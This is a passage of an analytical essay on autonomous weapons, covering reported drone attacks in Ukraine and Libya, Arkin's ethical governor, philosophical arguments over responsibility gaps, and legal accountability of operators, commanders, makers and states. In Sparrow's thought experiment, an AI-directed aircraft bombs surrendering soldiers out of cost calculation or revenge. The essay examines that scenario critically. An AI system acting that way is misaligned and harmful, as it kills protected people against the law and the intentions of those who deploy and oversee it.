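Wood's comparison with the grenade is weakest when someone surrenders. A grenade can't respond to a surrender either, but it explodes within seconds. A drone that hunts people for ten minutes may find a man who surrendered before it arrived. Miller's rules would protect him if a supervisor had time to judge each attack, but not during a mass attack, when Miller doesn't require a separate judgement about each attacker.

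#### If the weapon learns during its mission

Wood's and Miller's views are closest on weapons that learn. Wood's argument assumes that people have ultimate control over the program, and he says this rules out weapons that learn in the field. Miller wouldn't ban every weapon that learns, but he thinks such a weapon is likely to be more predictable if it can't update itself during a mission.

Their caution seems justified. Suppose a drone with several bombs finds two tanks parked under trees and begins to treat any large vehicle under a tree as a tank. Its fuel and supply of bombs would still limit the damage, but it would no longer be using the profile that the soldier approved, and the 2% error rate would no longer apply because the software had changed.

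### Arkin's ethical governor

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed software that might handle some situations that simple limits miss. His "ethical governor" would check each planned attack against prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and block any attack that broke one. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, described the argument for such software in a 2013 report. Its supporters judge robots against the people who would otherwise decide, which Heyns called "not always a very high standard". He added that if robots could obey the law better than people, armies might have a duty to use them.

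Miller objects that computers can't detect moral properties such as innocence, so they have to rely on physical markers. One of his examples is a rule to shoot only at armed "bipeds" in light-blue uniforms who aren't close to other bipeds. He doubts that any such markers correlate reliably with moral properties, and says that nobody has found any that do, despite strenuous efforts.

Miller's objection goes too far for some rules. Soldiers also rely on physical signs, such as a red cross on an ambulance or a white flag. Software that blocked every attack within 200 metres of a listed hospital could save lives without understanding why hospitals matter. The objection is much stronger for proportionality, which no formula can settle. It is also strong for signs that an enemy can fake or a frightened person may fail to give.

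A governor that relied on the weapon's own sensors would have a more basic problem. If the software mistook a bulldozer for a tank, the governor would apply the rules for attacking tanks and let the attack go ahead. The governor would need independent information, such as a map of building sites, to catch the error. Since a governor can only block attacks, it wouldn't cause wrongful attacks by itself. But commanders who trusted it might send the weapon into places they would otherwise have avoided.

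### Drones without a radio link

Jamming has been one of the main reasons for developing autonomous drones in the Russia-Ukraine war, according to UNN. A piloted drone is of little use if it loses its signal just before impact, so both sides automated the last stage of the attack. The operator chooses a target, and the drone locks onto it and steers itself the rest of the way. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), Ukrainian soldiers said in March 2026 that their Bumblebee drones, made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, could do this with or without a pilot, even under jamming.

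A drone that loses its link after locking on is much like a homing missile, because a person has already chosen its target. Human control is much weaker if the operator only sends the drone to an area and the drone chooses the target there. Public accounts of both sides trying this had appeared by late 2026.

The Ukrainian drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test from about two years earlier, in which his company supplied ten quadcopters with a "Terminator mode". They flew 3 to 5 kilometres to the front line in about ten minutes, then searched for targets with no connection to their operators. "Everything it sees will be killed," he told New Scientist, as quoted in Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026). Piloted drones sent afterwards found what he called a couple of soldiers and one truck. 24 Канал's *Автономний український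 дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* reports that there is no video of the attack, so the evidence that the quadcopters killed anyone is his account and the observations made with the later drones.

If his account is accurate, the army limited the area, and each drone's battery limited the time. The army seems to have set hardly any limit on the type of target. These limits may have protected civilians if none were near the front, but they did not protect soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. Ukraine's defence ministry still requires a person to confirm each target, and Kokhanovskyy says officials are discussing whether to relax the rule, according to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that a former defence minister has said Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets.

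There is much more evidence about a Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station. Meduza summarises a New York Times investigation based on the findings of Ukrainian officials and forensic experts. The drone was one of about six Molniyas flying together, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the drones but no antennas for contact with an operator. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that missing antennas don't prove a drone chose its target, since it could have been following a fixed route. Better evidence of target selection comes from an unencrypted computer containing pictures of the terrain and code that, according to the experts, showed which objects the drone had been trained to attack.

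Those experts work for one side in the war. New York Times reporters saw two similar drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers were its products. But the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings are correct, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this type.

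According to the investigators cited in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, people had sent the drone to the petrol station, and its software was looking for propane tanks when it arrived. The drone failed to steer around a building and exploded. On this account, its users had limited both the area and the type of target, but they had chosen a petrol station in a city. The drone did not stray into the wrong district or mistake a person for a soldier.

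### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many articles date the first autonomous killing to 2020, when forces allied with Libya's UN-backed government pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel reported in March 2021 that the government's allies had used piloted drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target under manual control or using machine vision. The panel wrote that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

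The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the UN panel's report did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating autonomously. The panel reported significant casualties, but the same offensive involved artillery, rockets and piloted drones. Kallenborn thought that the report "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, replied that the drone could have worked that way but that nobody outside knew whether it did. The manufacturer denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Miller therefore goes beyond the evidence when he cites the UN report as saying that a Kargu-2 tracked and attacked Haftar's soldiers without human intervention.

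Kallenborn noted that a Kargu-2 looks the same in both modes, so witnesses couldn't have settled the question either. Only its software or records could show which mode it was using, and a munition that works properly usually destroys them. The Ukrainian investigators learned as much as they did largely because some of the Russian drones failed to explode and nobody had encrypted the computer.

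## Whether anyone is morally responsible when an autonomous weapon errs

Investigators can learn from a crashed drone's computer which objects people trained it to attack, but not whether anyone deserves blame for the people it killed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts of moral responsibility require that the person had some control over what happened and knew enough to consider the possible consequences. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a waiter who serves food that a stranger has poisoned lacks knowledge.

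In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines undermine both conditions for responsibility. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does as long as it works as the manual describes. But if a machine changes its own behaviour by learning, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, where it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for a wrongful harm.

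This argument moves rather quickly from unpredictable behaviour to unknown risk. A casino can't predict any single spin of a roulette wheel, but it knows the odds. If a weapon has finished learning before its tests, testers can measure how often it errs, at least in conditions like those of the test. Matthias's description is a much better fit for a weapon that keeps learning in the field. It is also easier to give up one kind of weapon than to give up learning machines in general, and many states gave up anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty.

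### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, chose the option that Matthias had dismissed. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine has made no mistake about who they are. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it wanted revenge for other robots that the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should try instead, and argues as follows:

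1. An army fights justly only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible for what this machine did.
3. It would be unfair to hold the commander responsible.
4. Nobody can hold the machine itself responsible.
5. An army that uses such machines therefore doesn't fight justly.

Sparrow defends the first premise as the minimum respect owed to an enemy. He says that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. If nobody were responsible, courts would also have nobody to prosecute, so the rules of war would lose their force. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically have this result.

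The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army took on that risk. The more the machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned since they built it, the less they could predict or control it. Sparrow compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

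Commanders who order artillery fire are held responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this stops being fair once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence the attack without determining it. Holding the machine responsible would require being able to punish it, which he thinks is possible only if it can suffer in a way that moves us to sympathy. Losing such a machine in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, so there would be no point in sending it in a soldier's place.

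Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them completely but understand too little to be responsible themselves.

Sparrow's imagined machine is very different from current weapons because it has something like beliefs, desires and values, and can revise them. He wrote that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, though his examples included a cruise missile that could choose a target on reaching its area of operations. The Harpy, which compares radar signals with those in a library, seems to belong in the same group. His argument therefore doesn't apply to the Harpy, and it applies to newer weapons only so far as they resemble the machine he imagined.

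### The machine and its makers

Some philosophers would punish the machine. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate, describes Daniel Tigard's proposal to restrict what a harmful machine may do or rewrite its code. It also cites psychological research which found that people blame robots, and blame them more if the robots are more autonomous. None of this weakens Sparrow's fourth premise much. Rewriting the code of an aircraft that bombed prisoners repairs the aircraft and may save other prisoners, but it doesn't give the families anyone who can explain what happened. Miller excludes machines from moral responsibility because they have no consciousness and can't act for moral reasons.

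In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard (2017) rejects the argument that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. Oimann describes him as holding that an autonomous weapon is either a genuine agent or a human institution. If so, the blame should fall on the machine in the first case and on the people behind it in the second. Sparrow would reply that there can be cases in between, such as child soldiers, who are neither full moral agents nor mere instruments.

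The case for excusing the programmers is weaker. Oimann points out that the developers of autonomous weapons make some of the targeting decisions that used to belong only to users. But she criticises writers who think this closes the responsibility gap. Being responsible for a bad design doesn't by itself make a designer responsible for a particular attack, and a weapon may bomb the wrong people even if its designers did everything they should have.

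### What the commander controls

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, turn Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are responsible for the killings those children committed. They contrast this with the murder of the toddler James Bulger in 1993 by two ten-year-olds. The boys' parents had not armed them and sent them to fight, and Simpson and Müller assume the parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder. People who give a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it are negligent and responsible for the result, and the same applies if they give it to a machine.

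This is a good reply when an army uses a weapon it knows to be unreliable. It is less helpful when the army has tested the weapon thoroughly and found that it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, since using the weapon may not be negligent.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers a reply that doesn't depend on negligence. In his version of the case, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it mistakes surrendering soldiers for such targets. He says that a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is some order such that

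- if the commander gives the order, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if the commander doesn't give it, the outcome occurs in none of them.

By this test, the commander doesn't control whether the drone bombs these particular soldiers, because in a similar situation it might have bombed someone else or nobody. But the commander does control whether the region has a drone in it that may bomb someone, a risk that Himmelreich calls a "probabilistic outcome".

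Himmelreich points out that three claims can't all be true: that the commander didn't control the bombing of these soldiers, that responsibility requires control, and that the commander is responsible for that bombing. Some philosophers give up the first by defining control more loosely. Others give up the second, for example because they think people can be responsible for outcomes that depend on luck. Himmelreich gives up the third. He thinks the commander is responsible for imposing the risk, and that it's a mistake to look for separate responsibility for this one bombing.

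Himmelreich has a good example to support this distinction. A killer starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random, and the first captive dies. The killer had no control over which of them died, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Unlike the commander, however, the killer wanted someone to die, so Himmelreich adds a second example. The leader of a mountain rescue service orders a rescue that everyone knows is dangerous, and the injured climber and one of the rangers die. The leader may have done nothing wrong but must still explain the decision. Citing the philosopher Susanne Burri, Himmelreich adds that this duty might include an apology.

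Himmelreich argues that commanders would also know enough to be responsible, because armies test new weapons and tell commanders how often they fail. This is convincing for his own version of the case, since everyone knows that soldiers and machines sometimes misidentify people. He thinks the same reasoning covers Sparrow's version, in which an aircraft deliberately kills prisoners, but that is harder to accept. If no such aircraft had done anything similar in testing, its commander could hardly have foreseen that it would take revenge. Oimann adds that commanders train their soldiers but have much less influence on what a weapon learns.

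Himmelreich gives Sparrow part of what he wanted, since the families would learn who sent the drone and why. But Sparrow also wanted someone a court could try, and a commander who took a reasonable risk doesn't deserve punishment. The philosopher John Danaher calls this a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but no one is a suitable candidate. The gap would be a serious loss if machines committed deliberate atrocities, because the same crimes would then occur with no criminal to punish. It is much less clear why anyone ought to be punished when a well-tested drone makes a mistake.

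### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept this responsibility beforehand. In return for the prestige of the office, that person would answer for whatever the machines did, however unpredictable.

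This would at least tell the families who is accountable, and give the person who signed a strong reason to insist on careful testing. Oimann objects that such arrangements correct a bad outcome without showing that anyone was culpable. Like a minister who resigns over an unforeseeable accident, a general who signed would be accountable, but the signature alone wouldn't make it fair to blame them. If the general knew that the weapon was dangerous and approved it anyway, blame might be fair, but it would be fair even without the signature.

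### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

In his first premise, Sparrow also seems to hold machines to a higher standard than people. Soldiers panic and shells go astray, and sometimes nobody is to blame. Oimann cites Patrick Taylor Smith, who argues that human soldiers also act in ways their commanders did not order and could not have anticipated. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, whereas software can record the information it used and the options it rejected. Such records would help an inquiry find out what caused a death, but as Oimann says, knowing the cause doesn't settle who is morally responsible.

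Sparrow can reply that he accepts occasional accidents and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often autonomous weapons would leave nobody responsible, which no one has measured.

Simpson and Müller argue that it can be right to use a weapon even though nobody will be to blame for some of the innocent people it kills. They start with the example of a bridge, which engineers have to build to withstand certain loads and weather, and which inspectors have to check. If the bridge collapses because an engineer put too much sand in the concrete, or because someone drove a seven-tonne lorry over it despite a five-tonne limit, that person is to blame. But if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge, and building for such a flood would have been a waste of money, people may die without anyone being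 at fault.

Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system ought to be. For an autonomous weapon, this would include a limit on how often it attacks civilians. Governments would be to blame for failing to regulate the weapon, engineers for building it badly, and soldiers for using it outside its limits. If they all did their jobs and the weapon still attacked, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, there might be nobody to blame for that civilian's death.

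It may seem unfair to put civilians at risk to spare soldiers. Simpson and Müller answer with an example, drawn partly from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a small risk of death.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
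| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but seems wrong, because it makes a million people five times less safe than if nobody had acted. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think a good enough autonomous weapon would be like G. The soldiers who stay at home would face no risk, and the enemy's civilians would face less than they would from a human army. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the weapon put civilians at less risk than human forces would, and that this risk be as low as technology allows.

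These conditions are stricter than they look. The risk to civilians depends on the number of attacks as well as their accuracy. If soldiers make 100 attacks and wrongly kill a civilian in 5% of them, 5 civilians die. If a weapon wrongly kills a civilian in only 2% of attacks but is so cheap that the army makes 400, 8 die. The risk can also fall on average while rising for some people. If the weapon mistakes one model of tractor for a tank, farmers who own that tractor may be in more danger than they were from soldiers, which puts them in the position of the unlucky million under policy F. Simpson and Müller say that precautions must be justifiable to each person at risk, so they ought to forbid the weapon wherever people drive that tractor.

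Someone also has to measure the risk. Simpson and Müller note that one patient's hallucinations can't show whether a malaria drug is as safe as it should be, because that depends on how many other patients have them. The same is true of one civilian's death. An army that doesn't check whom its strikes have killed can't honestly say that a death was one of the few it had to expect.

Sparrow could still object that this treats the dead as statistics. Simpson and Müller reply that convention largely determines what counts as disrespect, and that people have got used to artillery, which also kills at a distance. They may be right that the horror of being killed by a machine will fade. But families will probably still want an explanation, and a government that chose the tolerance level could at least give them one.

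### Missing responsibility and shared responsibility

In many cases that look like responsibility gaps, several people are responsible but nobody can agree on how much. Oimann distinguishes responsibility gaps from the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who should answer for it, or a group seems responsible although it would be unfair to blame any one member. The group can still be held responsible. She also rejects the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity, so that each person's share shrinks as more people join in.

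Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap gives a useful test. A gap exists if a machine does something for which nobody is responsible, but for which a person would have been responsible had they done it themselves. Take the munition that hits an airport's civilian radar instead of a military one:

- If a designer copied an old list of signals, a tester skipped the civilian ones and a commander never looked to see whether there was an airport in the search area, then three people are at fault. Responsibility is spread among them, and there is no gap.
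- If everyone was careful, but the airport had switched on a new radar that morning with a signal just like the enemy's, a human crew relying on the same signal would have made the same mistake and been blameless. This is an accident.
- If everyone was careful, but any pilot would have seen the airliners parked beside the radar and would have been to blame for attacking, the death may fall into a real gap.

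Even in the last case, someone chose a weapon that can't recognise an airliner. If they knew it might be used near airports, Himmelreich would say they must answer for the risk. Real gaps in responsibility are therefore probably rare with current weapons, though they could become more common if weapons learn or behave in ways their testers could not have expected.

Miller gives the most detailed account of how several people can be responsible together. He describes a soldier who sees a man digging and suspects that he is planting a bomb. A drone sends back close-up pictures, and members of its crew study them and agree. The commander then gives the order and the operator fires. Miller considers this a joint action because each person does their part to achieve a shared end that none of them can achieve alone. He holds each of them responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others,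 for the man's death.

In Miller's example the crew is right. If the man had instead been mending a water pipe, and an analyst had hardly looked at the pictures, the analyst couldn't escape blame by pointing out that someone else fired. But that doesn't make everyone equally to blame, and Miller would usually punish commanders more severely than their subordinates.

Miller's account fits a drone crew better than it fits everyone behind an autonomous weapon. A programmer who worked on its software five years earlier may not have shared any aim with the crew beyond making a weapon that worked. Miller does say that designers and manufacturers share responsibility for a bad outcome if they knew the weapon was dangerously unpredictable. That seems right, but their knowledge of the danger makes them responsible whether or not they were part of a joint action.

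Miller also thinks that armies can prevent gaps in responsibility by giving people new duties. An army could appoint an officer to check every library of signals against a list of civilian radars. If a civilian radar stayed in a library because the officer hadn't checked, the officer would clearly be at fault. This only works if the officer has the list, the time to use it and the authority to withdraw the weapon, since otherwise the army would be blaming the officer for an error they couldn't have prevented.

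### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the danger of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure that they could do little to prevent. This protects the system and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which engineers design to collapse in a crash so that the people inside survive.

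In 2007, Sparrow described software that would show fighter pilots icons marking each object as friend or foe, and asked whether we could blame a pilot who fired because an icon was wrong. Pilots already depend on others in this way when no autonomous weapon is involved. Oimann summarises Merel Ekelhof's research on a planned F-16 attack with satellite-guided bombs, in which other staff choose and check the target before take-off. The pilot mainly flies to the right place, enters the coordinates and presses a switch when the computer suggests it. If the coordinates are those of a school, the pilot may have had the least chance of anyone to find out, despite being the last person to act.

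Commanders can also be wrongly blamed when an autonomous weapon errs. Oimann warns against blaming them merely because of their place in the chain of command. Sparrow wrote that armies preferred to hold the commander responsible, and he thought this risked punishing officers unfairly for things they could not control.

It is fair to blame operators only if they know, or are able to find out, what the weapon is about to attack. They must also know how the weapon fails, since someone who has only heard how accurate it is has no reason to doubt it. Ignorance doesn't excuse operators who skipped their training or ignored a warning on the screen.

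The people held responsible must be able to do something about the attack. For the on-the-loop weapons he finds easiest to accept, Miller requires that people can in practice override the weapon and have enough time and information to make a "reasonably reliable" judgement about whether to do so. A working override button doesn't meet this standard if the operator has two seconds to press it or is watching twenty other drones.

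Operators must also be free to refuse. An army may tell reviewers that they can reject any target and then remove the ones who reject too many. Such pressure reduces the reviewers' blame but doesn't always remove it. Miller holds that a superior's authority doesn't necessarily cancel a subordinate's responsibility, and that operators shouldn't fire if the attack would be unlawful. A reviewer who has ten minutes, sees children in the picture and approves the strike to please a superior is still to blame. Reviewers are mostly not to blame if they have only 20 seconds, a label and no useful picture, and an inquiry should then ask who set that time limit.

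Operators' moral responsibility also depends on what they were actually able to decide. When many aircraft attack at once, Miller judges the operator on whether they stopped the engagement when they should have, not on each shot. When a single attacker arrives too fast for anyone to make an informed judgement, he holds the commanders who decided to use the weapon responsible for the result.

The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 only partly meets these conditions. It could have held its fire, but its screen and its training gave it reason to shoot, so it would be harsh to blame the crew for the two deaths. An inquiry could fairly ask for an explanation from the people who wrote the criteria for recognising missiles, designed the training and sent the battery out without its communications equipment. They had more time to think than the crew.

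## How operators, commanders, makers and states are held to account in law

Criminal courts punish individuals, but a person can deserve blame for a death without having committed a crime. Civil courts can order companies to pay damages. The law of state responsibility lets one government make claims against another, and a government can owe compensation even for a death that was no single person's fault. An invented case shows how well each of these works when a machine chose the target.

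Two countries are at war, and one of them sends an autonomous drone to search the roads around a depot for ammunition trucks. The drone takes an ambulance marked with a red cross for a truck and attacks it, killing the driver, a nurse and two patients. There are four versions of what went wrong:

- A known defect: testers had reported that the software sometimes mistakes ambulances for trucks at dusk. The commander read the report and ordered a launch at dusk anyway.
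- An ignored warning: the operator's screen showed the words "possible medical vehicle" for 30 seconds. The operator had a working link and could have stopped the attack, but didn't.
- An area set too wide: the commander included the road to a hospital in the search area, although the trucks never used it.
- An unforeseeable fault: everyone took proper care, but a sensor failed in a way that no test had revealed.

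### The operator

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally attack medical vehicles that display an emblem such as the red cross. The ICC's prosecutor can take up a case if the attack happened in a member country, if the accused is a citizen of one, or if the UN Security Council refers the situation. Otherwise the case is left to national prosecutors, who often belong to the operator's own army.

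Article 30 of the statute requires intent and knowledge. The operator must mean to carry out the attack, and must either mean to cause the result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They must also know the fact that makes the attack a crime, in this case that the vehicle is an ambulance. An operator who honestly mistakes the ambulance for a truck doesn't have that knowledge, even if the mistake was careless.

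Only the ignored warning would help a prosecutor much. If the operator read the message, believed it and let the drone continue, they knew what it was about to hit. The defence could argue that failing to stop the drone isn't the same as directing an attack. The prosecutor could reply that the operator had started the attack, and that the law of armed conflict requires people to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is protected. But if the operator missed the warning because they were looking at another screen, they were only careless, which isn't enough for this crime. It is hard to prove which of these happened without a good record.

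Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason, is enough to convict someone of a war crime. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, convicting the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, held that a "wilful" attack on civilians includes a reckless one. In 2007 ICC judges at an early stage of the court's first case accepted something close to recklessness, but later rulings have required "virtual certainty" that the result will follow. Some lawyers still think recklessness can be enough in some cases, because Article 30 of the court's statute applies only "unless otherwise provided". The dispute matters for autonomous weapons because people who launch an imperfect machine usually know of a risk but hardly ever know that a particular mistake will happen.

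### The commander

Commanders can be criminally liable for their own orders and, under the doctrine of command responsibility, for their subordinates' crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit them. The prosecutor must also prove that the commander failed to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have them investigated, and that the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

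"Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, and a commander who never opened the testers' report might meet that standard. But Article 28 applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. In the case of the known defect nobody has, because the operator didn't know about the defect and a drone can't intend anything. A commander also can't deter a drone by threatening to punish it, or hand it over for trial.

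The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by Gerald Mako, is inconsistent about whether command responsibility covers autonomous weapons. It first says that the doctrine was made for human hierarchies and fails for these weapons. Later it calls the doctrine a key mechanism, under which a commander who uses a weapon with foreseeable and serious defects could be guilty of a war crime. The earlier passage is closer to the text of the statute, which also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. In the ambulance case, command responsibility applies if the operator knowingly let the attack proceed and the commander then covered it up.

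A prosecutor could instead charge the commander over the order to launch, but then Article 30 applies. If the defective software mistakes one ambulance in 50 for a truck, a mission that meets one ambulance has a 2% risk of attacking it, far below virtual certainty. If the commander orders 200 such missions, however, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The commander would then be almost certain that an ambulance crew would die, without knowing which one. Whether that is enough under Article 30 is unsettled.

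Setting an autonomous weapon's area of operation too wide probably isn't a war crime. It may breach the duty to take precautions, but the Rome Statute does not make failing to take them a crime.

### The maker

The ICC can try people but not companies, and an engineer who wrote the software years earlier is unlikely to have meant to help with a crime. The German research institute GIGA (2026) points out that such engineers work outside the military chain of command and may never learn how an army uses their work. The families would therefore do better to sue the company, usually in its home country. They would have to prove that the drone was defective and that the defect caused the deaths, which is difficult when the code and training data are secret.

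If the maker is American, it has a strong defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter co-pilot sued its maker because his son had survived a crash at sea but drowned inside the aircraft. He argued that the escape hatch was badly designed, since it opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor isn't liable under state law for a defective design if

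- the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
- the equipment conformed to them, and
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

In the case of the known defect, a maker that had passed on the testers' findings would probably be safe, while one that hid them would lose this defence. Machine learning could make the defence harder to use. If the Pentagon asks only for software that recognises 95% of trucks, and the maker decides how to train it, the families could argue that the government never approved a precise design. The defence might also not cover an unforeseeable fault in a single sensor, because that sensor didn't conform to the specifications.

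Even then, the families would face a second obstacle. In a case very similar to that of the ambulance, relatives of people killed when the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner sued the United States and several companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. It held that American law bars claims against the government over combat, and that letting people sue the makers would defeat the purpose of that rule.

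### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and a 1907 Hague convention obliges a state that breaks the laws of war to pay compensation "if the case demands". The government of the country whose people died usually brings the claim. It must show that the other state's forces carried out the attack and that the attack broke a rule, but it doesn't have to find a guilty individual.

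In the ambulance case, soldiers launched the drone on a commander's orders, so the launch was an act of the state whatever the software did next. The Lieber Institute's article argues that a weapon's acts are difficult to attribute to a state when the weapon behaves unpredictably, but that seems wrong here. Showing that the state broke a rule is harder than attributing the launch to it. In the first three versions of the case, the state probably did break one, because the army ignored a defect, failed to cancel an attack or searched a road it had no reason to search. If everyone took care and a sensor failed, the state may have broken no rule and owe nothing.

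Most claims fail because no court can hear them. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, can act only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Families who sue a foreign government in their own courts face the obstacle of state immunity. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts, even for crimes German forces had committed in the Second World War.

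Governments do sometimes settle. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million, up to $300,000 for each person, without admitting liability. The families waited almost eight years, and their government was willing to pursue the case.

### Whether existing law leaves a gap

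*Mind the Gap* (2015), published by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, makes the best-known case for an accountability gap. It accepts that someone who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to murder civilians would be guilty of a crime. In other cases, it expects that operators would lack criminal intent, commanders would have no criminal subordinate to answer for, and immunities would protect makers and governments from lawsuits. Victims in a war zone would also rarely have the money or evidence to sue in a distant country. With punishment so unlikely, it argues, the law would neither deter people from using dangerous weapons nor give victims justice. GIGA reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that responsibility is spread across many people, but an engineer's mistake doesn't excuse a commander who knows about a defect.

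The United States and some other governments reply that existing law is sufficient if states apply it, because people who use autonomous weapons have the same duties as people who use any other weapon. According to a report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine also holds commanders to their usual duties. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force major general, answered Human Rights Watch in a 2016 article subtitled "Much Ado About Nothing?". The strongest argument for this view is that national military law can punish carelessness, which the Rome Statute mostly does not. In the United States, a soldier who negligently fails to do their duty commits dereliction of duty, and killing someone through culpable negligence can be manslaughter.

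These offences could cover a commander who ignored the defect or drew the search area carelessly, as well as an operator who wasn't watching the screen. That leaves only unforeseeable faults, for which nobody deserves punishment. So the gap in the written law is smaller than Human Rights Watch suggests. But the charges depend on an army's willingness to prosecute its own people, and its record in cases without autonomous weapons is a fair test of that willingness.

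### War torts

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that these weapons may do things that look like war crimes, such as sinking a cruise ship, without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She proposed that states should have to pay for serious violations of international humanitarian law even if no individual is guilty, as in tort law, where a court can order compensation for a wrong without convicting anyone of a crime. In a 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, she extended this proposal to civilian harm from lawful acts of war.

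In the case of the unforeseeable fault, if a careful army hasn't broken any rule, the families might get nothing under the 2016 proposal but would be paid under the 2022 version. The last column of the table uses the 2022 version.

| | Operator | Commander | American maker | State now | State under war torts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known defect | No crime if unaware of it | War crime only if recklessness is enough; negligence under national law | Protected if it warned the army | Owes compensation | Pays |
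| Ignored warning | War crime if they understood it; otherwise negligence | Liable if they covered up the operator's crime | Protected | Owes compensation | Pays |
| Area set too wide | No crime | Negligence under national law | Not at fault | Owes compensation | Pays |
| Unforeseeable fault | No crime | No crime | Possible claim over a faulty part, but the combat rule probably bars it | Probably owes nothing | Pays |

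In 2015, Human Rights Watch considered compensation without fault and found it inadequate, because paying victims doesn't establish that anyone wronged them. A rich country might also treat the payments as a running cost, depending on their size. Suppose each mission has a 1% chance of killing a civilian, and a software check that costs $1,000 per mission would halve that chance. If the state owes $500,000 for each death, the check reduces the expected payment per mission from $5,000 to $2,500 and is worth buying. If the state owes $6,000, the check saves only $30, and an army that considered only money would skip it.

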